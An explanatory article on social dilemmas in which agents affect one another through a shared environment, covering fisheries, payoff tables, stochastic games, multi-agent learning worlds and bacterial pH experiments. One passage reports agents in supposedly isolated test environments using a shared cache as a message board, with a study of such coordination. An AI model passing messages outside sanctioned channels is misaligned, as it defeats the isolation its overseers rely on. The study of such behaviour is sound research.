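# Environmentally mediated social dilemmas: how a shared environment passes the costs of one agent's choices to others

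## Social dilemmas and shared environments: the basic ideas

An environmentally mediated social dilemma is a conflict between individual and common interest in which the parties affect one another only, or mainly, by changing something they share. Fishing crews that work the same stock may never meet, yet every tonne one crew lands makes fish scarcer for the rest. Bacteria in a flask feed on the same sugar and are exposed to one another's waste. People who submit jobs to the same computing cluster lengthen each other's wait. In each case, an agent, meaning whoever or whatever makes the choice, changes the condition, or *state*, of the shared environment, which then affects everyone who depends on it. Economists, ecologists, psychologists and computer scientists have studied such situations, often under different names.

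### Two conditions and a lake

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a standard definition of a social dilemma in *Social Dilemmas* (1980). Two conditions must hold. First, each agent gets a higher payoff from the selfish choice, called defecting, than from cooperating, whatever the others do. Second, all agents get a lower payoff if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Jagers, Harring and colleagues (2019) started from the same two conditions in *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, a study of problems as large as climate change and antibiotic resistance.

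Dawes also wrote the conditions as inequalities. Take a group of N agents. Let C(m) be the payoff to a cooperator when m agents in all cooperate, and D(m) the payoff to a defector when m agents cooperate. Then the group faces a social dilemma if

1. D(m) > C(m + 1), for every m from 0 to N − 1, and
2. D(0) < C(N).

The first line has "+ 1" because, when m others cooperate, an agent can either defect and get D(m) or join them as cooperator number m + 1.

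Suppose two factories, A and B, stand on a lake and draw their water from it. Each can treat its waste or dump it raw. Each factory that dumps saves 3 units of money but dirties the water, which costs both factories 2 units each. The table shows what each factory gains or loses compared with when both treat their waste. A's payoff comes first.

| | B treats | B dumps |
|---|---|---|
| **A treats** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
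| **A dumps** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If only one factory dumps its waste, it saves 3 but loses 2 from the pollution, for a net gain of 1, while its neighbour loses 2. If both dump, each saves 3 but loses 4, 2 from each factory's waste, for a net loss of 1.

If B treats, A gets 1 by dumping and 0 by treating. If B dumps, A gets −1 by dumping and −2 by treating. Dumping is better for A by 1 in both cases, so A dumps. B faces the same payoffs and dumps too. Each ends up with −1, although each would have got 0 if both had treated.

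Dumping creates a dilemma only if it saves a factory between 2 and 4. If it saved less than 2, the dumper's own share of the damage would outweigh the saving, so it would not dump. If it saved more than 4, the saving would exceed the total damage to both factories, and they would be better off if both dumped.

Game theorists call the outcome in which both factories dump a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. If one factory starts treating its waste while the other keeps dumping, its payoff falls from −1 to −2. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, and Dawes calls it "deficient" when there is another outcome that every player prefers, as there is here. On this lake, dumping gives a factory a higher payoff whatever its neighbour does. An equilibrium requires only that each agent's choice be best given what the others are doing now,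 so some games have several equilibria, some much worse than others.

The reasoning assumes that the factories care only about the payoffs in the table, but people often care about other things too. Dawes describes an experiment, run with McTavish and Shaklee, in which groups of eight played a dilemma once for real money. When the players could not talk, 31% cooperated. When they could, 72% did, though defection still paid each of them more. So the two conditions for a dilemma describe people's incentives, but it takes experiments to find out how people respond to them.

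### Externalities, public goods and common-pool resources

When A dumps, the 2 that B loses is an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on someone other than the chooser. The 2 that A loses through its own dumping is an ordinary cost, which A takes into account. Dawes borrows the economist James Buchanan's definition, that an externality is present when one person's behaviour affects others without their explicit agreement. Externalities can also be welcome. Dawes gives the example of Adam Smith's baker, who bakes for profit and so feeds the town.

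The two conditions compare each agent's payoffs only with that same agent's other payoffs. It may seem simpler to define a social dilemma by its externalities, as a case in which the harm to others exceeds the gain to the chooser. The lake fits that definition, since a dumper gains 1 and its neighbour loses 2. Dawes rejected it because it requires adding up gains and losses across different people, such as a driver's convenience and the bad air that a cyclist breathes. Avoiding this is an advantage with shared environments, whose users often want different things from them. For example, a factory and a swimmer can be in a dilemma over the same lake, and we can identify it without weighing the factory's gains against the swimmer's losses.

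Economists also classify what people share. In her Nobel lecture *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom distinguished goods by how hard it is to keep people from benefiting and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Both attributes range from low to high. A *public good*, such as a weather forecast, is hard to withhold, and using it takes nothing from anyone else. A *common-pool resource* is also hard to withhold, but each unit taken is lost to the others. Private goods, such as food, are easy to withhold, and no one else can eat what one person has eaten.

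Ostrom lists lakes among the common-pool resources. The fish in a lake fit this category, and so does the water if it is scarce. Clean water is closer to a public good. If A treats its waste, B gets cleaner water whether or not B treats its own, and B's enjoyment of the clean water does not make it dirtier for A. A single lake can therefore present both problems, depending on which of its properties is at stake. Dionisio (2006) argued that using up a common resource is not equivalent to failing to contribute to a public good, because the two differ in whether one agent's use reduces what is left for the rest.

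Two laboratory games in Dawes's review illustrate the contrast. In the "take some" game, each of three players holds up a red or a blue poker chip. Each red chip earns its holder $3 but costs all three players, including the holder, $1 each. Each blue chip earns its holder $1 at no cost to anyone. Everyone ends up with $1 if all three choose blue and nothing if all three choose red, but choosing red always pays the individual $1 more. Dawes likens the choice to polluting. In the "give some" game, each of five players either keeps $8 or has the experimenter give $3 to each of the other four. Each player receives $12 if everyone gives and $8 if everyone keeps, but keeping pays the individual more whatever the others do. Giving in this game resembles contributing to a public good.

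### Sharing a lake and helping a partner

Much research on cooperation concerns direct exchange, in which one player gives something up to help a particular partner. Suppose that each of two neighbours can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. If both help, both gain 1. If only one helps, the helper loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither helps, both stay at 0. Subtracting 1 from each payoff gives the factory table, with "help" in place of "treat".

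So the two situations are formally the same game, the prisoner's dilemma. It is named after a story of two suspects who each do better by confessing, although both would do better if neither did. In the earlier paper *The Commons Dilemma Game*, Dawes built an experimental game for dilemmas over common resources and noted that it reduces to a prisoner's dilemma with only two players.

The likeness weakens when there is a third party. A neighbour who gets no help in return can stop helping that one person and keep helping everyone else. A factory can't target its punishment this way. If a third factory, C, stands on the lake and B dumps waste to punish A, then B and C each pay 2 as well. Dawes emphasized this difference and argued that the repeated two-person game was a poor model of most social dilemmas. In that game, all the harm falls on one known opponent, each player knows exactly what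 the other did, and each can reward or punish the other with the next move. In larger groups, the harm spreads and the culprit may stay anonymous. For example, a factory can measure dirty water at its intake without learning who dumped the waste.

The two cases can also differ in timing. In the helping game, the partner receives the 2 when the helper loses the 1. In the lake, waste may remain after the factory that dumped it has closed. The payoff table doesn't show this delay because it lists only what each pair of choices is worth, not how the effect travelled from one factory to the other.

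### From the pasture to the culture flask

In 1833 the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd asked, "Why are the cattle on a common so puny and stunted?" (reprinted in the magazine *The Land*). He answered that farmers who add cattle to a private field take the extra grass from their own herds, but on a common they take most of it from other people's animals.

The mathematics of these dilemmas came from the study of fisheries. In 1951 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) reports that he found landings had not risen for years, although the numbers of traps and fishermen had grown substantially. *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (Gordon, 1954) attributed most of the problems that people called depletion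 or overexploitation to the fact that the sea yielded no economic rent, or surplus over the cost of fishing it.

Two of Gordon's equations, which Parent and colleagues reproduce, show how one crew's work reaches another through the fish:

- P = a − bL: the fish population P equals its maximum, a, less an amount that grows with the total catch, L.
- L = cEP: the total catch grows with the fishing effort, E, and with the number of fish.

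More fishing effort increases the total catch and leaves fewer fish, so every crew brings in less per hour at sea. Suppose, for illustration, that the maximum fish population is 100 and each fish caught reduces the population by one. Each unit of effort lands a tenth of the remaining fish and costs as much as 2 fish are worth. With 10 units of effort, 50 fish remain and each unit lands 5. The catch is 50, the cost is 20, and the fishery as a whole earns 30. Newcomers see crews landing 5 fish at a cost of 2, and they keep joining until effort reaches 40 units. Then 20 fish remain, each unit lands 2, and the catch of 80 equals the cost of 80, so the fishery earns nothing.

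These equations leave out time, so the fish do not breed and this year's catch does not affect next year's. Parent and colleagues found in the archives that the biologist Milner Schaefer joined economics to biology three years after Gordon, whom textbooks often credit with it. Schaefer did so by adding a model of how a fish population grows. Until then, the environment in the theory was little more than a fixed rule for converting effort into catch.

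The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the general argument famous in 1968 as the "tragedy of the commons", apparently without connecting it to the work on fisheries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom replied with evidence that people who share a resource often make their own rules and follow them.

The subject's name came from biology, later than its basic ideas. In *Environmentally Mediated Social Dilemmas* (2018), Estrela, Libby and colleagues argued that theories of social evolution usually count how much one organism helps or harms another but leave out the sugar, toxin or shelter through which it does so. They proposed also classifying behaviour by whether an organism produces or consumes such a thing. The paper is an opinion article with no new experiments, and its examples are mostly microbes, though they expected the scheme to be useful for social animals and humans too. One of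 them, Michael Hochberg, summarised the main point in *The complexity of the commons* (2018), a Santa Fe Institute news release, saying that what two people or two microbes do to each other may depend on the state of the environment as well as on the two of them.

Researchers now also study these dilemmas in simulations where computer programs use the resource. A *learning agent* is a program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). A *language-model agent* is a large language model that observes, decides and acts over many steps. For example, it might read how many fish are left in a simulated lake each month and choose how many to catch.

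In the table for the two factories, dumping has a cost of 2 that reaches both of them at once. Most real lakes are more complicated, because the environment can change when a cost arrives and who bears it. Waste can build up for years before anyone notices harm, and a current can carry it to a shore where nobody dumps anything.

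## When a dilemma counts as environmentally mediated

Estrela and colleagues named these dilemmas but did not define them mathematically. They distinguish direct contact between microbes, such as one cell injecting a toxin into another, from the effects microbes have on each other through their shared chemical surroundings. This distinction is harder to make in a harbour, a market or a computer simulation, where agents may affect one another in several ways at once. A payoff table does not help, because it leaves out the environment.

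### A game with a state

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced a kind of game in which the environment does appear. In a *stochastic game*, agents act over many periods, and their choices help to determine the situation they face next. The standard definition, as in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), has these parts:

- s, the current state.
- aᵢ, the action of agent i, and a, the list of everyone's actions.
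- rᵢ(s, a), the payoff to agent i in this period.
- p(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′.
- γ, the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff next period counts beside one now.

Researchers also call this a Markov game because the next state depends only on the current state and actions.

Another agent's action can reach agent i by two routes. It can enter this period's payoff, or it can change the next state. In the pure case of environmental mediation, only the route through the state is open:

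1. rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ), so agent i's payoff depends on the state and on its own action.
2. p(s′ | s, a) depends on the actions of everyone.

Such a game is a social dilemma if Dawes's two conditions also hold for payoffs added up over time.

The lake with two factories fits this form if the waste takes a year to do its damage. Let s be the number of factories that dumped last year, and let aᵢ be 1 if factory i dumps this year and 0 if it treats its waste. Factory i then earns 3aᵢ − 2s, and next year's state is the sum of the two actions. With γ = 0.9, a factory that dumps gains 3 now and loses 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 next year, so it comes out 1.2 ahead while its neighbour loses 1.8. If both dump, each gains 3 but loses 3.6, so this is still a dilemma despite the delay. It would not be one if γ were below 0.75, because the 3 that each factory saves would exceed the discounted damage from both, 4γ.

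Economists have studied several games close to the pure case. In the lake game of *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources* (2025), each agent benefits from releasing phosphorus into a lake, and the accumulated phosphorus harms them all. In *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019), the shared state benefits the agents instead of harming them. For example, two manufacturers might depend on the same supplier, and either can pay to improve a condition that raises both firms' profits.

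The reverse arrangement appears in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026), where each player's reward depends on everyone's actions but each player's state changes only with its own actions. *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities* (2010) similarly distinguishes games that couple players through their states from games that couple them through their actions.

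### Holding the state fixed

The definition implies a test in which the other agents act differently but something else, such as a cleaning crew, keeps the state on exactly the same path over time. If agent i's payoff changes, the others are affecting it directly. In the pure case it cannot change, because each period's payoff depends only on the state and i's own action. For example, Factory A's payoff is the same whether or not B dumps, provided the water is equally dirty either way.

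Whether a dilemma counts as environmentally mediated can depend on how long each period is. In Gordon's fishery, a crew's catch over a season depends on how much everyone fishes that season, so the crews seem to affect one another directly. If we divide the season into hours, a crew's catch in any hour depends almost entirely on the fish present when the hour begins. The period should be short enough that the state reflects what the others have done.

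A more serious problem is that almost any game will pass the test if we can put anything into the state. For example, the game between the two neighbours who can each give up 1 so that the other gains 2 would pass if we recorded each morning's help as part of the state and delivered the benefit in the afternoon. So the test needs a limit on what counts as the environment. *Dynamic Potential Games in Communications* (2015) has a useful notation for this, which divides the state into components and specifies which of them can influence which players. The water level of a lake influences everyone who uses the lake, while the contents of one player's purse influence only that player. An effect is environmentally mediated if it passes through a component that affects whoever uses the environment, and direct if it falls on one agent's own property or body.

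With that limit in place, stealing from a neighbour's net counts as direct harm. If a thief takes ten fish from the net, the neighbour loses ten fish, though the stock in the lake stays the same. If the thief had caught those ten fish in open water, the neighbour would have lost only through the reduced stock. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a simulated game close to this case. Two players collect apples in separate rooms, and one of them can press a button that removes every remaining apple from the other's room. The button changes only the state, so without the limit the game would count as environmentally mediated. With the limit it does not, because those apples were never available to anyone but the player who lost them.

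Penalty beams are direct too. In the main games of Hughes and colleagues, a player can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target, whatever the condition of the apples. The beam in Gathering, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), is a less obvious case. Two hits remove a player from the game for a while. Nobody gains or loses points for a hit, and the shooter benefits only by having the apples to itself. The beam is still direct, because it removes a particular player whom the shooter chooses.

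Many worlds mix direct and environmental effects, so it helps to ask whether the dilemma would remain without the direct effect. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Without the game's penalty beam, each player would still prefer to leave the cleaning to others, so the dilemma is mainly environmental. In Gathering, where apples return on a timer, removing the beam would also remove the choice between attacking a rival and leaving it alone.

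A queue for a computing cluster passes the test because, for a given backlog, it makes no difference who submitted the jobs. Crowding at a single moment is a less clear case. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes two externalities in a shrimp fishery. Each boat leaves less shrimp for the others, and boats that crowd together also raise one another's costs. The crowding fails the test if only the shrimp stock counts as the state, since it raises costs even when the stock is fixed, but it passes if the state also includes how crowded the fishing ground is. Crowding may also curb overfishing by making fishing more expensive.

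Prices can also mediate between agents. If other people's orders push up the price of computer chips, a buyer cares about the price, not who placed the orders. Whether this is also a dilemma depends on whom we count. Buyers as a group may do better if they all order less. But the seller receives whatever extra a buyer pays, so the higher price does not leave everyone worse off. Economists call this price effect a pecuniary externality and usually treat it separately from pollution, which destroys something of value.

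Infection can pass directly, as when a person coughs on a colleague, or through a shared environment, as when someone contaminates a well that others drink from. Models of large populations often treat even person-to-person infection as a shared condition. In *Social dilemmas of sociality due to beneficial and costly contagion* (Cooney, Morris and colleagues, 2022), healthy individuals catch a disease at the rate σpI, where σ is how often individuals meet, p is the chance of transmission at a meeting and I is the infected share of the population. The rate doesn't depend on which individuals they meet. The same meetings also spread something useful, such as information about food. Cooney and colleagues found that evolution leads to more contact than is best for everyone if the useful thing spreads more easily than the disease, and to less than is best if the disease spreads more easily.

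### Carrying costs and carrying messages

Suppose several agents keep notes in a shared file. The file passes the fixed-state test because its contents affect an agent that opens it in the same way regardless of who wrote them. Yet it seems different from a polluted lake, because a note does nothing to an agent that never reads it, while dirty water harms a factory whether or not anyone there measures it.

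We can make this difference exact by also holding agent i's own actions fixed. If a change in the state still alters i's payoff, the medium carries a cost or a benefit. If the change matters only because i observes it and acts differently, the medium carries a message. Some media carry both. For example, a thin fish stock reduces the catch for the same effort, and a crew can also infer from it that others have been fishing. A shared file carries a cost if it slows down as it grows, because every reader then waits longer.

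Biologists call coordination through traces left in a shared medium *stigmergy*, a term from work on insects in the 1950s. Paredes García (2026), in *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems*, describes it as a loop. One agent's action changes the medium, and what another agent observes there determines its next action, which changes the medium again. Some traces last until someone alters them, while others, such as scent trails, fade by themselves. The model has agents, actions, observations and responses but no payoffs, so it can describe how ants coordinate but not whether they face a dilemma.

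Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, studied this loop in language-model agents. Their experiments followed an incident in July 2026 in which agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI test environments used a shared software cache as a message board. In each trial, four agents received short arithmetic tasks and a memory store that the instructions described as the agent's own workspace. No agent was told that others existed. Two of the four each had half of the same problem. In one trial, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another the digits of 659838 (39). The answer to both tasks was the product of the two sums, 1,326, so neither agent could finish without the other's number.

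With a shared store, both agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the right answer in 49 of 50 trials. A second researcher rebuilt the experiment independently and got 47 of 50. When each agent had an identical-looking private store instead, the result was 0 of 50 in both versions. Everything one agent contributed to the other's success therefore passed through the store. The store carried only a message, because the right answer was 1,326 whatever the store contained.

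GPT-6 Astra's agents seem to have written their notes for themselves, since they saved their intermediate results in all 50 trials whether or not anyone else could see them. To find the partner's number, an agent had to look again after the partner had written it. Agents read one another's entries in 50 of 50 trials when they were told to "check your workspace again before submitting", but in only 1 of 50 without that instruction.

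Messages can also mislead agents. In one trial, two agents with unrelated problems saved their results under the same name, and the second entry replaced the first. The agent that had stored 52 later read 77, but recognised the mistake and submitted 52.

The experiment involved a shared environment but no social dilemma. Saving a number used one of an agent's 20 steps, but no agent gained by keeping its number from its partner.

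### Finding a dilemma in a simulated world

We can check Dawes's conditions for the lake by reading the table, but most simulated worlds don't come with one. A learning agent sees part of a map and takes small steps, often a thousand or more before the game ends. The labels "cooperative" and "defecting" apply to its *policy*, the rule by which it turns what it sees into what it does, because no single step amounts to either. Researchers therefore need to find cooperative and defecting policies before comparing payoffs.

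Leibo and colleagues obtained theirs by training agents under different conditions. When apples were scarce and a hit removed a rival for a long time, agents in Gathering learned to fire often. When apples were plentiful and removals were short, they fired less. The researchers labelled the aggressive policies as defecting and the peaceful ones as cooperating, played them against each other and averaged the rewards. The result is an *empirical payoff matrix* with four entries: R if both cooperate, P if both defect, S for a lone cooperator and T for a lone defector. They counted a game as a social dilemma if

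1. R > P,
2. R > S,
3. 2R > T + S, and
4. T > R ("greed"), P > S ("fear"), or both.

The factory table has R = 0, P = −1, S = −2 and T = 1, so it meets all four conditions, with both greed and fear. Dawes's definition requires both. The broader definition also includes the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best together, but each is safer hunting alone if the other might not come. If they trust each other, neither has a reason to defect.

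Most of the dilemmas that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. They also found prisoner's dilemmas in Wolfpack, a game where two wolves earn more if both are close by when one of them catches the prey. Yet agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Payoff matrices leave out how hard each policy is to learn, and this probably explains the difference, since aiming at a rival is the harder skill in Gathering and hunting together is the harder skill in Wolfpack.

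It also leaves out how one agent affects another. In Gathering, the measured conflict is over whether to shoot a rival. In Wolfpack, a wolf's reward depends on where the other wolf is standing. Neither dilemma is mainly environmental, although their payoff matrices look just like the lake's. A researcher could check this for Gathering by running the fixed-state test in the simulator, forcing the apples to follow a recorded sequence while different opponents play.

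With more players the matrix becomes unwieldy. Five players with two policies each would need 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues used a *Schelling diagram* instead, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what one player would get by cooperating and by defecting, for each number of other players who cooperate. These are Dawes's C(m + 1) and D(m), drawn as two curves. For a lake with five factories and the same costs as before, the curves are parallel lines:

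| Other factories that treat | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from treating** | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| **Payoff from dumping** | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |

Dumping always pays 1 more, but everyone gets −7 if all dump and 0 if all treat.

Hughes and colleagues drew such diagrams for Clean Up and for Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. They produced cooperators and defectors by changing the rules. In Harvest, they stopped cooperators from picking apples where few were left. In Clean Up, they removed defectors' ability to clean and gave cooperators a small reward for the group's success. Both games met conditions for a dilemma much like those of Leibo and colleagues.

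Clean Up is also a dilemma for people. In experiments reported in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), the average payoff was about 372 when everyone cooperated and 110 when everyone defected.

A Schelling diagram depends on how the researchers define cooperation. If they define a cooperator as a player barred from picking from sparse patches, for example, a milder restriction might give different curves. The diagram also shows how many players cooperate, but not where they are. In Harvest, a greedy player in a fragile patch can do more damage than one in a rich patch, but the diagram shows only their average payoff.

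Neither method measures how much agents would have to care about one another for the dilemma to disappear. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, proposed a number for this. Suppose that each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward, Rᵢ, and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

R′ᵢ = s·Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards).

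The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest share of their own payoffs that agents can keep while all of them still prefer to cooperate. In the two-factory lake, dumping raises the dumper's payoff by 1 and lowers its neighbour's by 2. If each factory keeps a share s of its payoff and gives the rest to the other, the dumper's net gain is s − 2(1 − s), which is negative if s is below 2/3. The dilemma therefore disappears once each factory hands over more than a third of its payoff. A lower s* means a harder dilemma. With n agents, the lowest possible value is 1/n, at which every agent receives an equal share of the total.

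To estimate s* in simulated worlds, Willis and colleagues first trained agents that kept all their rewards, then lowered s in steps and continued the training. They looked for the highest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured. They tried three worlds:

| World | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
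| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | not a dilemma |

In the first two worlds, agents had to give away at least about 70% of their rewards before selfish groups reliably turned cooperative. In Commons Harvest, the average total was 295 when agents kept a third of their rewards and 540 when they kept 29%.

Willis and colleagues found that eating green mushrooms in Externality Mushrooms is the better choice even for a selfish agent, so the game is not a social dilemma. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when the others eat the new growth. Agents that started training in a full group ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and all got low rewards, because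 they had failed to learn what was good for them rather than because their interests conflicted. Even if the game were a dilemma, it would fail the fixed-state test, because eating a green mushroom rewards the other agents immediately.

Unlike Dawes's definition, the self-interest level requires adding up the rewards of different agents. The estimate also depends on how training begins. Cooperation emerged at a somewhat higher s when Willis and colleagues started from agents that had learned alone rather than from selfish groups. The best groups of seven in Commons Harvest collected fewer apples than one agent working alone, because they had trouble coordinating. "Full cooperation" in these estimates therefore means the best result the trained agents achieved, which can be well below the best possible in the environment.

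## Four ways of acting on a shared environment

A factory can harm its neighbour by dumping waste in their lake or by drawing too much water out of it. It can help by filtering the water or by stocking the lake with fish. Estrela and colleagues built their classification on this contrast. For any behaviour, they ask whether the organism produces or consumes something in its surroundings, which they call an environmental factor, and whether this helps or harms others. The answers give four kinds of behaviour:

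| | The factor is helpful | The factor is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **The organism produces it** | enriching | polluting |
| **The organism consumes it** | depleting | detoxifying |

In the 1960s, the biologist William Hamilton classified social behaviour only by its effects on survival and reproduction. In his scheme, enriching and detoxifying both count as helping, and polluting and depleting both count as harming.

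Bacteria provide examples of all four:

- **Enriching.** Many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that bind scarce iron and carry it back to cells. Neighbours that make none can use them too.
- **Detoxifying.** Some bacteria make enzymes called beta-lactamases, which break down penicillin and similar antibiotics. This also protects the cells around them.
- **Polluting.** Cells excrete waste such as lactic acid and acetate, which at high concentrations slows the growth of the producer and its neighbours.
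- **Depleting.** Cells that feed on the same sugar leave less for one another. A strain that grows fast but wastes sugar can outcompete one that grows slowly and turns more of it into new cells.

In one row of Hamilton's scheme, organisms cooperate by enriching or detoxifying the environment. To do this they have to make something, usually at a cost that free-riders avoid. In the other row, they cooperate by holding back from polluting or depleting the environment.

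Which label fits a behaviour depends on the setting. Siderophores also bind toxic metals, so releasing them can either enrich the environment or detoxify it. Hydrogen is a waste product that harms some of the bacteria that release it, but it is food for methanogens, microbes that turn it into methane. Methanogens keep the hydrogen level low enough for these bacteria to keep growing.

### When one factor is enough

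If we ignore the environment, we can describe how two organisms interact by each one's effect on itself and on the other. Each of these four effects is either positive or negative, which gives 16 combinations, or 10 if it doesn't matter which organism comes first. Estrela and colleagues found that a single environmental factor can produce six of these ten relations, while the other four need at least two.

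Multiplying the signs of the effects shows why. Let a be +1 if an organism produces the factor and −1 if it consumes it. Let h be +1 if the factor helps the organism and −1 if it harms it. The effect of organism 1 on organism 2 is a₁h₂, because organism 1 changes the factor and organism 2 responds to it. The four effects are a₁h₁, a₁h₂, a₂h₁ and a₂h₂. Their product is (a₁a₂h₁h₂)², which is always +1, so with a single factor the number of negative effects must be even.

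| Negative effects | Number of relations | Can one factor produce them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 2 | no |
| 4 | 1 | yes |

Suppose that organism 1 helps both itself and organism 2, while organism 2 helps organism 1 but harms itself. Only one of these four effects is negative, so a single environmental factor can't produce them all, but two factors can. For example, organism 1 might release an enzyme that frees sugar for both, while organism 2 excretes a waste that is toxic to itself but food for organism 1.

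All four effects are negative when each organism harms both itself and the other. This can happen either because both deplete the same sugar or because both pollute their surroundings with the same acid.

### Bacteria that make their medium unliveable

Acidity is convenient to study because it affects nearly all microbes and is easy to measure and control. Chemists measure it as pH, which is 7 in a neutral liquid, lower in an acidic one and higher in an alkaline one. In *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions*, Ratzke and Gore (2018) first took 119 strains of bacteria from a single grain of soil and grew them in a medium containing glucose and urea. Nearly all of them shifted the pH from its starting value of 7.

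Ratzke and Gore then chose four laboratory species that differ in how they change the pH and in which pH suits them. If we take acid as the environmental factor, they fill the four cells of the classification:

| Species | Makes the medium | Grows or survives better in | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lactobacillus plantarum* | more acidic | acidic conditions | enriching |
| *Serratia marcescens* | more acidic | slightly alkaline conditions | polluting |
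| *Corynebacterium ammoniagenes* | more alkaline | alkaline conditions | detoxifying |
| *Pseudomonas veronii* | more alkaline | acidic conditions | depleting |

Every day, the researchers moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium and counted the cells that could still form colonies. *P. veronii* made its medium so alkaline that the population died out, which they call "ecological suicide". The population survived when they added ten times as much phosphate buffer, which resists changes in pH, and also when they supplied fewer nutrients. So the cells died because of how they changed the medium, which was not lethal when fresh. The buffer worked mainly by delaying the change in pH, so that the cells spent less of each day in harmful conditions. It often changed the final pH only slightly.

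Buffer had the opposite effect on *C. ammoniagenes*, which needs to make its medium alkaline to do well. In an acidic medium, this species survived only if enough cells were present at the start to raise the pH together. Extra buffer made the pH harder to raise, so the population needed more cells to survive.

The four species also affected one another through the pH:

- When *L. plantarum* and *C. ammoniagenes* grew together, whichever started out more abundant drove the other to extinction. Without glucose and urea, the pH stayed steadier and both survived.
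- In a very alkaline medium, *L. plantarum* survived only when *S. marcescens* was there to lower the pH.
- *P. veronii* killed *L. plantarum* along with itself.
- In a moderately buffered medium, *P. veronii* died out alone but survived with *S. marcescens*, which pushed the pH the other way.

Ratzke and Gore had predicted these four outcomes with a simple model that tracks only the population of each species and the acidity. The model wrongly predicted that *S. marcescens* would die out alone in the very alkaline medium. It also allows for two species that would each die out alone but survive together, but the researchers could not produce this in the laboratory.

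A similar rescue occurred on a solid surface in a later experiment. Ronin, Hansen and Burmølle (2025), in *Co-cultivation rescues suicidal Paenibacillus amylolyticus swarms*, studied *P. amylolyticus*, a bacterium that spreads across agar plates in a thin, moving layer. When it grew alone, it made its plate strongly acidic within a day, and after three days far fewer of its cells could form colonies than when it shared the plate with *Stenotrophomonas maltophilia*. *S. maltophilia* raised the pH again, starting from the centre of the plate.

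To check that pH was responsible, the researchers fixed it with buffers. At pH 6.7, *P. amylolyticus* stayed abundant without its partner, and at pH 5.0 having the partner no longer helped. Timing also mattered, because cells from a three-day-old swarm of *P. amylolyticus* alone did not start growing again within 48 hours, even in a medium with a better pH. A stain showed that many of these cells were still active, so they had stopped growing rather than died, which a colony count alone could not have shown.

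*S. maltophilia* reached no higher numbers in the shared swarm than alone, though it spread to new parts of the plate. It may have detoxified the plate as a side effect of its metabolism. Estrela and colleagues call detoxification incidental if natural selection did not favour the trait that causes it for that effect.

These experiments show that bacteria can ruin an environment they all depend on, but not that the bacteria face a social dilemma. In a social dilemma, a cell would also do better by changing the pH than by leaving it alone, whatever the other cells do. One could test this by mixing *P. veronii* with a mutant that cannot make the medium alkaline by splitting urea. If the ordinary cells outgrew the mutants while the whole population headed for extinction, both of Dawes's conditions would hold.

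The pH that suits a species can also evolve. Mougi (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in microbial interactions*, modelled an acid-producing and an alkali-producing species whose preferred pH adapts to the conditions they create. Predictions based on fixed preferences were reliable only if the two species were evenly matched in how fast they grow and change the pH. If both species push the pH in the same direction, adaptation can prevent them from dying out. This theoretical result suggests that what Ratzke and Gore saw over a few days may not hold over many generations.

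### Cleaning a river to grow apples

Clean Up, the game that Hughes and colleagues used alongside Harvest, is an artificial case of detoxifying. Five agents share a map with a river and an apple field, and an agent earns 1 point for each apple it eats. On each step there is a 50% chance that more waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing when it reaches that limit. The river starts out full of waste, so nobody can score until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no points, and an agent can't pick apples while it is at the river.

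Unlike the factories on the lake, the agents don't cause the pollution. They can only remove it or leave it for someone else.

Self-interested learning agents do very badly in this world. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents that shared their rewards in the way Willis and colleagues proposed. The table shows how much weight each agent gave to another agent's reward compared with its own.

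| Weight on another agent's reward | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average return** | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |

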